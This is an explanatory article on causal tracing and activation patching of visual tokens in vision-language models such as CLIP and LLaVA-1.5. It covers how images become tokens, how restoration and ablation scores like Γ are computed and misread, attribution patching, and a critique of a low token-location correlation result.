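# Causal tracing of visual tokens in vision-language models

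## How a vision-language model turns an image into tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and text, usually a question, and produces text. It first cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A visual token is the vector that represents one patch, or several merged patches, inside the model. Causal tracing is one method for finding which of these vectors an answer depends on. Researchers corrupt the picture, restore chosen vectors to their original values, and measure how much of the original output returns.

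The evidence is split on whether a model's answer about an object depends on the tokens at the object's location. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing and found that the most influential tokens often lie outside the object that the text refers to. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024), overwriting the tokens at an object's location with uninformative ones often stopped the model from recognising the object. Whether these results conflict depends partly on what a token is and how closely it corresponds to a particular place in the image.

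### One photograph through LLaVA-1.5

Interpretability researchers often use LLaVA-1.5, an open model, because its design is simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which has three parts: a vision encoder that turns image patches into visual tokens, a connector that converts those tokens into inputs the language model accepts, and the language model itself.

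Suppose a photograph of a kitchen table measures 640 by 480 pixels and comes with the question "What colour is the mug?" The encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the photograph must first be made square. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, pad the picture, while Neo and colleagues describe cropping it. The choice changes which tokens correspond to which parts of the scene. With padding, the photograph shrinks to 336 by 252 pixels and blank bands fill the rest, so 144 of the 576 tokens correspond to nothing in the scene. A mug 160 pixels wide and high then takes up 6 by 6 patches. With cropping to the central square, the same mug takes up 8 by 8 patches, but up to half of it is cut off if it is near the left or right edge.

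The encoder then divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a scheme that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced with the Vision Transformer. For an image of height H and width W and patches of side P, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{336 \times 336}{14 \times 14} = 576,$$

a grid of 24 by 24. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), and a learned matrix turns them into a vector of 1,024. To this the encoder adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each slot in the grid, since nothing else in the input marks where a patch came from. It also puts one extra vector at the head of the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and serves to collect information about the whole image.

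The encoder has 24 layers. LLaVA-1.5 takes the 576 patch vectors from the second-to-last layer and passes them to the connector, a small two-layer network that converts each one into a token of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The connector produces one token per patch vector and does not mix information between patches.

The language model, Vicuna, receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and generates its answer one token at a time. Its causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes first, the visual tokens cannot attend to the question, and the encoder does not receive the question either. LLaVA-1.5 therefore computes the same visual tokens for the kitchen photograph whether someone asks about the mug or the window. The question makes a difference only when later positions, those of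 the question and the answer, attend to the visual tokens.

### How content leaves its patch

The reading happens through self-attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information. In each layer the model compares a token with the others, gives every one of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, with the attention step reduced to a single unit, the state h of token i after layer l is

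$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + a_i^{\,l} + f_i^{\,l}, \qquad a_i^{\,l} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here v_j is the content from token j, and α_ij is the weight of that content for token i. For each token i, these weights add up to 1. The term f is the result of a further step applied to token i alone.

In the language model, the sum over j stops at token i, but the vision encoder has no mask, so its sum covers the entire image from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the f step is local, while attention is global throughout. After a single layer, the vector that started as a piece of bare wall can contain information about the mug. After 23 layers, we can still tell from a token's number where it started, but not what its vector contains. The term h at layer l−1 carries the token's earlier state forward, so the token probably keeps some connection to its original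 patch, though the architecture does not guarantee this. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a token's place in the grid from its vector, and the classifiers succeeded in the encoder's early layers but largely failed by its last.

"The token at the mug" means the token that came from the part of the image showing the mug. We need experiments to find out whether that token holds the information about the mug, and whether other tokens hold it too.

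### CLIP scores, LLaVA answers

The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, an older system where Kumar S and colleagues began their tracing. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity between the image and text vectors of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. Given an image and a text, CLIP returns a single number, the cosine similarity of their vectors. It can rank "a red mug" above "a blue mug" if given both phrases, but it cannot generate text. Radford and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIP can only choose among the concepts it is given, whereas a captioning model could produce new ones.

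CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 also use the patch tokens differently. In the Vision Transformer versions of CLIP, the image vector comes from the final state of the class token. A patch can affect the image-text similarity score only through information that reaches the class token, directly or through other patches, so whatever a patch token contains after the last attention step has no effect. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch tokens themselves to the language model, which can attend to each of them at every layer.

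CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 use the same image encoder. *Imp* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5's two training stages, and the encoder stays frozen in both. However, a different component processes the encoder's output in each model, and the tasks differ too. CLIP learned to match whole pictures with whole texts, so a kitchen in the background may properly raise the score for a phrase about a mug. The background has much less to contribute when LLaVA-1.5 is asked directly about the mug's colour. For both reasons, showing that a token affects CLIP's score does not establish that it would affect LLaVA-1.5's answer.

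### Merged patches and tiled images

LLaVA-1.5 keeps one token per patch, but many later models do not. InternVL, another family of open models, departs from this scheme in two ways.

InternVL 2.5's encoder takes squares of 448 by 448 pixels and turns each into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. The model then merges each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, so the language model receives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 tokens, per square. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on InternVL 2.5, describes this reduction as carried over from the previous version. Each merged token covers 28 by 28 pixels. If the rim of a mug crosses that area, the mug and the table share a vector, and an experimenter editing the language model's input cannot change one without changing the other.

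The second departure is tiling. InternVL cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, called local views, and encodes each independently. It also encodes a shrunken copy of the entire image, called the global view. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), which introduced InternVL 1.5, reports up to 12 tiles in training and up to 40 in testing. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates that InternVL3.5 uses 1,280 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels, with 256 for each of the four tiles and 256 for the shrunken copy.

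In that example, a token from a tile covers 28 by 28 pixels of the original, and a token from the thumbnail covers 56 by 56. Every part of the mug appears twice, once in detail and once coarsely, in tokens that are far apart in the sequence. If the mug straddles a border between tiles, the encoder processes its halves separately, because attention inside the encoder does not cross from one tile to another. If an experimenter removes the mug's tokens only from the tiles, a complete but blurry mug remains in the thumbnail. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that InternVL-3.5 locates objects mostly from the global view (the thumbnail), while the local views (the tiles) mainly help it name small objects. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) avoids the complication of having two copies by restricting InternVL3.5 to a single view.

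The number of visual tokens can also depend on image size. The Qwen-VL family resizes images dynamically instead of tiling them. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models on images of increasing size and found that the number of visual tokens grew substantially for Qwen-VL but changed little for InternVL. The share of the visual evidence in one token therefore varies between models and, in some models, between images. This complicates any comparison that restores tokens one at a time.

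Some connectors, such as the Q-Former, condense an image into a small fixed set of vectors. *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024) lists 32 tokens for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which both use the Q-Former. Each token can draw on every patch, so it has no single location in the image that would place it inside or outside an object such as a mug.

### The target region

The target region is the part of the image that shows the object a question or phrase refers to. Annotators mark it with a box or with a mask that follows the object's outline. A box is less precise because it can include background, such as the bit of table visible through a mug's handle.

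Researchers then have to translate the region into tokens, which they do in different ways. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count a token as part of the object if its patch overlaps the mask by even one pixel. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, count a patch if its centre falls inside the box. *PROVE* (2026) assigns each patch the fraction of its area that belongs to the region, and allows for a target that doesn't fill any patch. Kumar S and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), the area the patch and box share divided by the total area they cover.

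These choices give noticeably different results for the same mug. If the mug's box is 6 patches wide and 6 high but sits a quarter of a patch off the grid in both directions, the one-pixel rule selects 49 tokens and the centre rule selects 36. A patch in the middle of the mug scores 1 by the fraction of its area inside the box, but only 1/36, about 0.03, by IoU, because the box is 36 times as large as the patch. A low IoU for a single patch can therefore mean either that the patch misses the object or that the object is big.

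The region also marks only where the object is, but other parts of the image can contain evidence about it. For example, a saucer and a kettle make a mug more probable, and answering a question about what stands to the left of the mug requires pixels outside the mug.

### Attending, reading and altering

Claims that a model "uses" some part of an image often combine three questions that need different experiments. One is where the model attends. The weights α in the formula above measure this directly, and researchers often draw them as heat maps over the image. But a weight gives only a token's share of a mixture, and the content that the token contributes may be close to zero or have no effect on the output. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that CLIP matches images and captions better when certain attention-absorbing tokens are replaced by ordinary neighbours in its final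 layers.

Researchers also study what information can be read from a token. They train a small classifier on the vectors, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did for position, or compare the vectors with words. Success shows that the token contains the information in a form the method can detect, but not that the model uses it. The method can also miss information that the model does use. For example, Liu, Shi and colleagues compared CLIP's patches with the name of an object in the picture and checked whether the best-matching patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 14.0% of cases when they used the patch tokens as they leave the encoder, and in 68.9% when they used the terms that the same patches add to the class token in the last layer. Testing only the final patch tokens would therefore miss much of CLIP's information about where objects are.

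The third question is how the output changes when someone alters a token, and answering it requires an intervention. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions that a model answers correctly from a clean photo and wrongly from a degraded one. It restores selected image tokens to their clean values at successive stages of the encoder, connector and language model, and checks whether the right answer returns. The results of interventions can contradict what a reading of the tokens suggests. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), masking the patches that score highest against the class token, which are mostly background, barely affects classification, while masking low-scoring patches sharply reduces accuracy.

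The dispute over tokens outside the target region is about this third question. Heat maps and classifiers can help researchers choose where to intervene, but they aren't enough to answer it.

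## What restoring or removing a token can show

Researchers test whether a visual token matters to an answer by running the same model several times and changing only that token's vector. They can restore the token in a damaged run, as causal tracing does, or damage it in an intact run, as ablation does. The two methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders even when both are applied correctly.

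### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

Suppose CLIP scores the kitchen photograph against the phrase "a red mug". In the clean run, the model processes the original photograph, and the researcher records the score, s_clean, and every token's vector at every layer. In the corrupted run, the model processes a damaged copy, for example one with random noise added, and returns a score, s_corr, that is usually lower. The patched run also starts from the damaged copy, but at one chosen layer the researcher replaces one token's vector with the one recorded in the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a third score, s_patch.

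The causal contribution of that token at that layer is the share of the lost score that the replacement recovers:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}} .$$

Γ is 0 if restoring the token made no difference and 1 if restoring that single vector brought back the whole score. Researchers also call any replacement of this kind activation patching, whichever run the new values come from.

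CLIP's architecture fixes some values of Γ in advance. Only the class token's final state enters the score, so restoring that token after the last layer must give Γ = 1, and restoring any patch token there must give Γ = 0. These values are useful for checking the code but not for learning about the photograph.

Kumar S and colleagues note that Γ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. One cause is evidence against the answer. If the photograph shows a blue mug that lowers the score for "a red mug", restoring a token on the red mug while the blue one stays blurred could raise the score above its clean value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same problem in language models, where some components consistently lower the score of the right answer. Restoring only half of the helpful components can then look like a full recovery, which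 Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem.

### From language models to BLIP

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the three runs to find where a language model recalls a fact. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and then restored internal states one at a time. The approach comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

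Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points. This effect at the subject was the new finding. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects at the end of the prompt, immediately before the prediction, but considered those unsurprising.

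A year later, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the method to BLIP, which has a question encoder, where the question tokens attend to the image, and a decoder that produces the answer. Palit and colleagues divided each recovered probability by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which gives Γ in the form above. They corrupted all 577 patch embeddings of the image but restored states only in the question encoder and the answer decoder. Over 200 questions, mostly about colour, the large effects were in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder.

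Those results concern the layers at which image information affects the answer and don't identify which part of the image it comes from. Palit and colleagues also offered two possible explanations for the layer results: the image may not matter to the earlier layers, or the final layers may override what the earlier ones contributed. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, from 2025, still described causal tracing as little used in multimodal models. Kumar S and colleagues instead restored the vision encoder's patch tokens, which made it possible to compare each token's Γ with its position in the image.

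### When the gap is small

Γ is a ratio, so a small denominator makes it large. Suppose CLIP's score is 0.31 in the clean run, 0.29 in the corrupted run and 0.305 in the patched run. Then

$$\Gamma = \frac{0.305 - 0.29}{0.31 - 0.29} = \frac{0.015}{0.02} = 0.75 .$$

The token seems to carry three quarters of the effect, although restoring it moved the score by only 0.015. If the damage had lowered the score to 0.11, the same rise would have given a Γ of 0.075. A small gap between the clean and damaged scores also magnifies chance variation. If the patched score varies by 0.005 from one noise sample to another, Γ varies by 0.25 when the gap is 0.02 and by 0.025 when it is 0.20. If the damaged picture scores higher than the clean one, the denominator is negative, so a token that raises the score gets a negative Γ.

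For a single picture and phrase, every token has the same denominator, so a small positive gap does not change their ranking. But when researchers average Γ over several pictures, a picture that the corruption barely affected can dominate the result. Suppose a second picture has a gap of 0.20, and restoring a token recovers 0.01. Its Γ is 0.05, and the example above has a Γ of 0.75, so the average is 0.40. Yet the two restorations together recovered only 0.025 of the 0.22 that the corruption removed, or 11 per cent.

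Meng and colleagues avoided this by reporting differences in probability without dividing them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides them but compares models only on facts for which their clean probabilities are similar. Palit and colleagues addressed the problem when choosing the noise strength. They tried values from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, because patching becomes trivial with too little noise and no restoration can succeed if there is too much. The simplest safeguard is to publish the three raw scores next to Γ.

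The choice of score also matters. CLIP provides only a similarity, but for a model that writes answers, s could be the probability of the right word or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A Γ based on probabilities may therefore give most of the credit to whichever token makes an already likely answer the most likely one. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, but warn that this difference also grows when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and corruptions could lead to different conclusions.

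### What comes back with a restored vector

A high Γ at a late layer is ambiguous because attention mixes information between patches. If restoring a token that began as a piece of wall raises the score for "a red mug", the wall itself may have mattered, or the token may have contained information about the mug that attention had moved there in earlier layers. Before the first layer, only the first explanation is possible, because each token's vector depends only on its own pixels and position.

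Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer even though the input words stay corrupted. Restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs a clean "Peace". Restoration can therefore find the component that combines the evidence but miss the components that supply only part of it.

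### Sufficient and necessary

In a patched run, every token at the chosen layer except the restored one comes from the damaged picture. A high Γ therefore shows that the restored token is sufficient to bring the score back without other clean tokens at that layer. In ablation, all the other tokens are clean, so a fall in the score shows that the removed token was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring a token denoising and removing one noising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

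There is an exact relation between them. Let S be a group of tokens at one layer, and suppose the researcher removes it from the clean run by inserting the vectors that the same tokens had in the corrupted run. The layer then contains corrupted vectors inside S and clean ones everywhere else. Restoring everything outside S in the corrupted run produces exactly the same mixture, so the later layers give the same score. If L(S) is the share of the clean-to-corrupted gap that removing S costs, then

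$$L(S) = 1 - \Gamma(\text{all tokens outside } S).$$

A group of tokens is necessary exactly to the extent that everything else is insufficient. The formula for the damage caused by removing a token does not include that token's own Γ, so we cannot predict either value from the other.

*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* uses this identity inside the language model, with the image tokens as one group and the later text tokens as the other. In LLaVA-1.5, restoring the text tokens was enough to repair half of the repairable answers from about layer 8.7 onwards, and restoring the image tokens was enough until about layer 10 (fractional depths are interpolated between layers). Between those depths, either group alone usually suffices. An experimenter who only restored image tokens there would correctly conclude that they carry the answer, and one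 who only removed them would correctly conclude that the model can do without them.

The identity requires the inserted vectors to come from the same corrupted run. Many ablation studies instead insert zeros, an average vector or the tokens of a grey image, so they differ from restoration studies in both the direction of the test and what replaces the clean tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an average slightly better than zeros, since zero has no special meaning inside the network, but they note that both tend to put the model in more unusual states than values from a real run do. Nanda's *How to think about activation patching* also warns that performance may collapse simply because the model has received something unlike its normal input. A drop after removing the mug's tokens is therefore stronger evidence that the model relies on them if removing the same number of tokens elsewhere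 causes a smaller drop.

### Four tokens on the mug and one on the wall

A small invented example shows how restoring tokens one at a time can mislead. Four tokens lie on the mug and one on the wall behind it. The model scores 0.8 if at least three mug tokens are clean, plus 0.2 if the wall token is clean. The clean run scores 1 and the corrupted run 0, so each patched run's score equals its Γ.

Restoring any single mug token leaves the other three corrupted, so the condition fails and Γ is 0. Restoring the wall token gives 0.2. A ranking by Γ therefore puts the wall token first and all four mug tokens last, and across these five tokens the correlation between Γ and lying on the mug is −1. But restoring all four mug tokens together gives 0.8, and removing all four from the clean run leaves 0.2, so the mug accounts for four fifths of the score.

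Removing tokens one at a time does not solve the problem here. If one mug token is removed, the other three still meet the condition and the score stays at 1, whereas removing the wall token lowers it by 0.2. Restoring and removing single tokens both wrongly rank the wall token first, because the model uses tokens jointly.

If any one clean mug token is instead enough for the 0.8, restoring a single mug token gives 0.8, while removing one has no effect because three others remain. This is redundancy, where several tokens contain the same information. If the model needs all four tokens, restoring one has no effect, but removing one causes a drop of 0.8. The table lists the results under each condition.

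| Intervention | At least three of four needed | Any one enough | All four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one mug token: score gained | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Restore the wall token: score gained | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Restore all four mug tokens: score gained | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remove one mug token: score lost | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remove the wall token: score lost | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove all four mug tokens: score lost | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

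The rows for a single mug token change with the condition, but the rows for the whole mug do not. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extreme cases as logic gates. When two components form an AND gate, restoring either one alone has no effect, and removing either one breaks the behaviour. In an OR gate, restoring either one alone brings the behaviour back, and removing either one alone has no effect.

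The sum of the single-token Γ values is a rough check on whether tokens contribute independently. Restoring every token at a layer must give a Γ of 1, so the values for independent tokens would also add up to 1. The sum is 0.2 when the model needs three of the four mug tokens, and 3.4 when any one is enough. A sum far below 1 suggests that tokens work only in combination, and a sum far above 1 suggests redundancy. A sum near 1 does not prove independence, because a real model may combine both effects so that they cancel.

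Averaging over many combinations helps only partly. Suppose a researcher restores the five tokens in random order and credits each with the rise in score it produces. Under the three-of-four condition, the third mug token restored is credited with the entire 0.8, and each mug token is third in a quarter of all orders. Every mug token therefore averages 0.2, so the wall token no longer ranks first but still ties with each mug token. The mug's larger effect appears only when the averages for its four tokens are added together, giving 0.8 against the wall's 0.2.

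Inside a network, we'd expect a smoother response than a sharp threshold, so a lone mug token would probably have a small effect instead of none. But the choice of score can itself create a threshold. Suppose each mug token adds 1 to the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, and the answer flips once the total passes 2.5. The contributions are additive, but an experimenter who records only whether the answer is right would see no effect from any single mug token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploratory work for this reason. With a right-or-wrong score, many contributors can look unimportant, and one can look decisive because it happened to push the total past the threshold.

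Tokens outside the object can also carry redundant information. If a group of tokens on the wall holds a complete copy of the information about the mug, restoring either that group or the mug's own tokens gives the full score, and removing only one of the two doesn't lower it. So if the answer doesn't change when the mug's tokens are removed, the model may still use them. A large drop in the score would be more informative, because it would show that the remaining tokens could not make up for the missing ones.

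Some networks compensate even without a stored copy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads in language models that become active only when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the same job. In one study they cite, these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the original head's contribution. If vision-language models have similar backups, the effect of removing a token will understate the token's usual role.

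Nanda notes that dealing with redundancy often requires patching several activations together, but researchers then have to choose which ones. An image in LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, which form about 31.7 million different groups of three, too many to test them all. Researchers can instead restore all the tokens in the target region of the image, or rank the tokens individually and restore the highest-ranked ones together.

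### Attribution patching

Even ranking tokens individually takes a lot of compute. CLIP's encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, so restoring each patch token at each layer takes 13,824 patched runs for a single image and phrase. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these restorations from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which is normally used in training and computes how a score responds to small changes. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching.

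The backward pass gives a gradient for each token, a list of slopes that specify how fast the score would rise if each number in the token's vector increased slightly. The method multiplies the gradient by the change that a real restoration would make:

$$s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}} \;\approx\; \left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{h}\, s \,\Big|_{\text{corrupted run}} .$$

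Here h is the token's vector at the chosen layer. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly as h moved from the corrupted vector to the clean one. But networks are nonlinear, and restoring a token often changes h a lot, so the estimate can be inaccurate.

Attribution patching's estimate can be far from the true effect. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve, and restoring a token moves x from −4 to 1. The score rises from 0.018 to 0.731, a gain of 0.713. The curve is nearly flat at x = −4, with a slope of about 0.0177. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in x, which is 5, and predicts a gain of 0.088, about one eighth of the true gain. Using the slope at the clean end, x = 1, gives 0.98, which is more than a third too high.

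Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways the method overlooks important components in language models. One is saturated attention. If an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, the gradient is near zero, even though a full replacement might change the weight a lot. The other is cancellation. A component may affect the output directly and also through later layers, with effects in opposite directions. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small.

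Estimates can also be too large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated effects with those measured by real patching in a small language model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as them. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better than a slower method did, averaged over their tasks.

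For Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the main source of error is how the rest of the network responds to the change. Curvature at the patched component itself turned out to be a poor guide. They measured both in language models and found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, with almost no correlation between the two. Writing δ for the change in the vector and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, they correct the estimate by adding

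$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta .$$

They also divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the S-curve example, the correction is 0.213 and the score is 2.4, well above 1. The corrected estimate, 0.301, is still less than half of the true gain of 0.713. For large changes, they divide the path into several steps and correct each one, and five steps give 0.729 in the example. Their experiments covered language models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the error for image tokens is still unknown. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists the adequacy of the linear approximation among the field's open problems.

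*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries* applies attribution patching to image tokens. It ranks the tokens using the gradient from the run on the degraded photo, then measures repair rates by actually restoring the highest-ranked ones, so only the ranking relies on the approximation. The paper compares this ranking with simpler alternatives, including one based on gradient length alone, which ignores how much each token changed. In the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, attribution patching needed 14.6 tokens to reach half of the recovery achieved by restoring all tokens, while gradient length needed 25.3. The advantage was larger in InternVL3.5, with 13.4 tokens against 45.2. But gradient length did slightly better in Qwen2-VL, with 11.1 against 12.2, and clearly better in Qwen3.5, with 14.8 against 22.6.

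Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter and then confirming the top candidates with real patching. The confirmation step removes false alarms but cannot recover a token that the filter ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the filter could have missed.

Making attribution patching more accurate would not help it measure joint effects. It estimates the effect of restoring one token alone, so even a perfect version would give each mug token a value of 0 under the three-of-four condition. Adding the estimates for several tokens does not give the effect of restoring them together. Zhang and Wang show that joint patches introduce an extra term for every pair of tokens, and 576 tokens make 165,600 pairs. Restoring the group itself takes one more run of the model, and the score includes every interaction among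 the group's tokens.

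## Restoring one token at a time in CLIP

Kumar S and colleagues tested whether the tokens that most affect CLIP's score lie on the object that a phrase describes. For each of 100 image-phrase pairs, they corrupted the image by adding Gaussian noise to its pixels. In each run, they restored a single token at a single layer and calculated Γ, the share of the lost image-text similarity that came back. They compared each token's Γ with the IoU between its patch and the box around the object.

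The correlation between Γ and IoU was 0.062, which looks very weak on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. When Kumar S and colleagues calculated it for each layer separately, it stayed low throughout the encoder, with a small rise in the later layers. They conclude that a token can strongly affect the score without lying on the object, and report similarly low correlations for larger vision-language models.

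In one example, they map Γ across layers and tokens for the phrase "the lady with the blue shirt". They also describe a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of only 0.049, but don't say whether it comes from the same photograph. Several other high-ranking tokens didn't overlap the box.

The late rise may occur because only the class token enters CLIP's score. A patch token restored in a late layer has few attention steps left to affect the class token, so its direct contribution matters most. Liu, Shi and colleagues found that these direct contributions match object locations much better than the final patch tokens do, which would fit a late rise. The correlation is undefined after the last layer because Γ is 0 for every patch token there.

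Kumar S and colleagues leave out details that affect the interpretation, including the dataset, the version of CLIP, the noise level, and the type of correlation and its margin of error. They also don't say whether they pooled the tokens of all images or averaged one correlation per image. Without the raw scores, we can't tell whether the Γ of 0.718 reflects a large recovery or a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores. It is also unclear whether they excluded the class token, which has no location in the image but has a large effect on the score in late layers.

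The paper's appendix describes a separate experiment with pictures of tangled strings, in which a model has to find the other end of a given string. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this more reliably when each string had its own colour than when all strings had the same colour. Kumar S and colleagues base this on a single instance of the puzzle and give no accuracy figures. They didn't restore any tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence about where influential tokens lie.

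### A low IoU inside the box

The token with an IoU of 0.049 may lie entirely inside the target. The calculation behind this point, like the other worked examples below, is an illustration and does not come from *Where To Look?*. If the box covers an area of A patches, and a fraction c of the token's patch lies inside it, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{A + 1 - c}.$$

A patch wholly inside the box has an IoU of 1/A, which is only 0.05 for a box of 20 patches. The example's IoU of 0.049 could come from a patch wholly inside a box of about 20.4 patches, or from one about half inside a box of 10. A patch outside the box would have an IoU of 0, so the strongly influential token in this example overlaps the target at least partly.

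The share of the image that such a target would cover depends on the version of CLIP. Radford and colleagues trained Vision Transformer versions that divide the image into 49, 196, 256 or 576 patches. A box of 20.4 patches would cover 42% of the image in the 49-patch version, 8% in the 256-patch version and 3.5% in the 576-patch version.

The fraction c, which *PROVE* uses, measures a token's position better because it does not shrink as the object gets larger. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), a study of which visual tokens a model can do without, uses a yes-or-no version of c, assigning a token to the object if the object's mask covers more than half of the token's patch.

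### What a correlation of 0.062 could mean

A correlation of 1 is the wrong standard for this experiment. Suppose an image has 256 tokens, of which 20 lie wholly inside the target. One of those 20 tokens recovers the entire score when restored, and no other token recovers anything. All the influence is then inside the target, but 19 target tokens have the same IoU as the influential one and a Γ of 0. The correlation is

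$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{255} \times \frac{236}{20}} \approx 0.22 .$$

More generally, if k equally influential tokens all lie among the T target tokens of an image with N tokens, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(N-T)}{T\,(N-k)}} .$$

With five influential tokens instead of one, the correlation rises to 0.48. It reaches 1 only if all 20 target tokens have the same influence and no other token has any. We have little reason to expect this even from a model that relies entirely on the object, because a woman's face and shirt collar may be far more informative than the plain cloth below.

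If the single influential token lies outside the target, the correlation is about −0.02, compared with 0.22 if it lies inside. The correlation would average about 0.06 if the token lay inside the target in 34 of 100 images, which is more than four times the 8 or so expected by chance. Real Γ values are less tidy than in this simplified example, so the 34 isn't an estimate for CLIP. But a correlation of 0.062, though it looks negligible, is compatible with a substantial concentration of influence on the target.

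The maximum also depends on how many patches the model uses. The table gives the correlation for a single influential token inside a target that covers about 8% of the image.

| Patch tokens in the image | Tokens in the target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 196 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 576 | 46 | 0.14 |

A result of 0.062 would be about an eighth of this value in the 49-patch version of CLIP but nearly half of it in the 576-patch version.

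The tokens with no overlap with the box are better evidence for the claim of Kumar S and colleagues, since their patches lie outside the target. But most tokens in most images lie outside the target. If the box covers 8% of the image, 92% of the tokens are outside it, and five tokens picked at random from the 256 would all lie outside in about 66% of images. Finding several high-ranking tokens with no overlap is therefore unsurprising even if influence has nothing to do with location. A target of 8% is not unusually small, since the average target covers 10% of the image in *RefBench-PRO* (2025), a benchmark in which models find the object that a phrase describes.

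### Combining images with different boxes

If 0.062 comes from pooling the tokens of all 100 images, differences in box size could have lowered it. For example, one photograph might have a target of 4 patches and another a target of 64. A patch wholly inside the small target has an IoU of 0.25, and a patch wholly inside the large one has an IoU of about 0.016. Suppose every target token in both photographs has the same Γ and all other tokens have a Γ of 0. The correlation is then 1 within each photograph but only 0.44 when their 512 tokens are pooled, because the tokens on the large object have almost the same IoU as tokens that miss their target completely.

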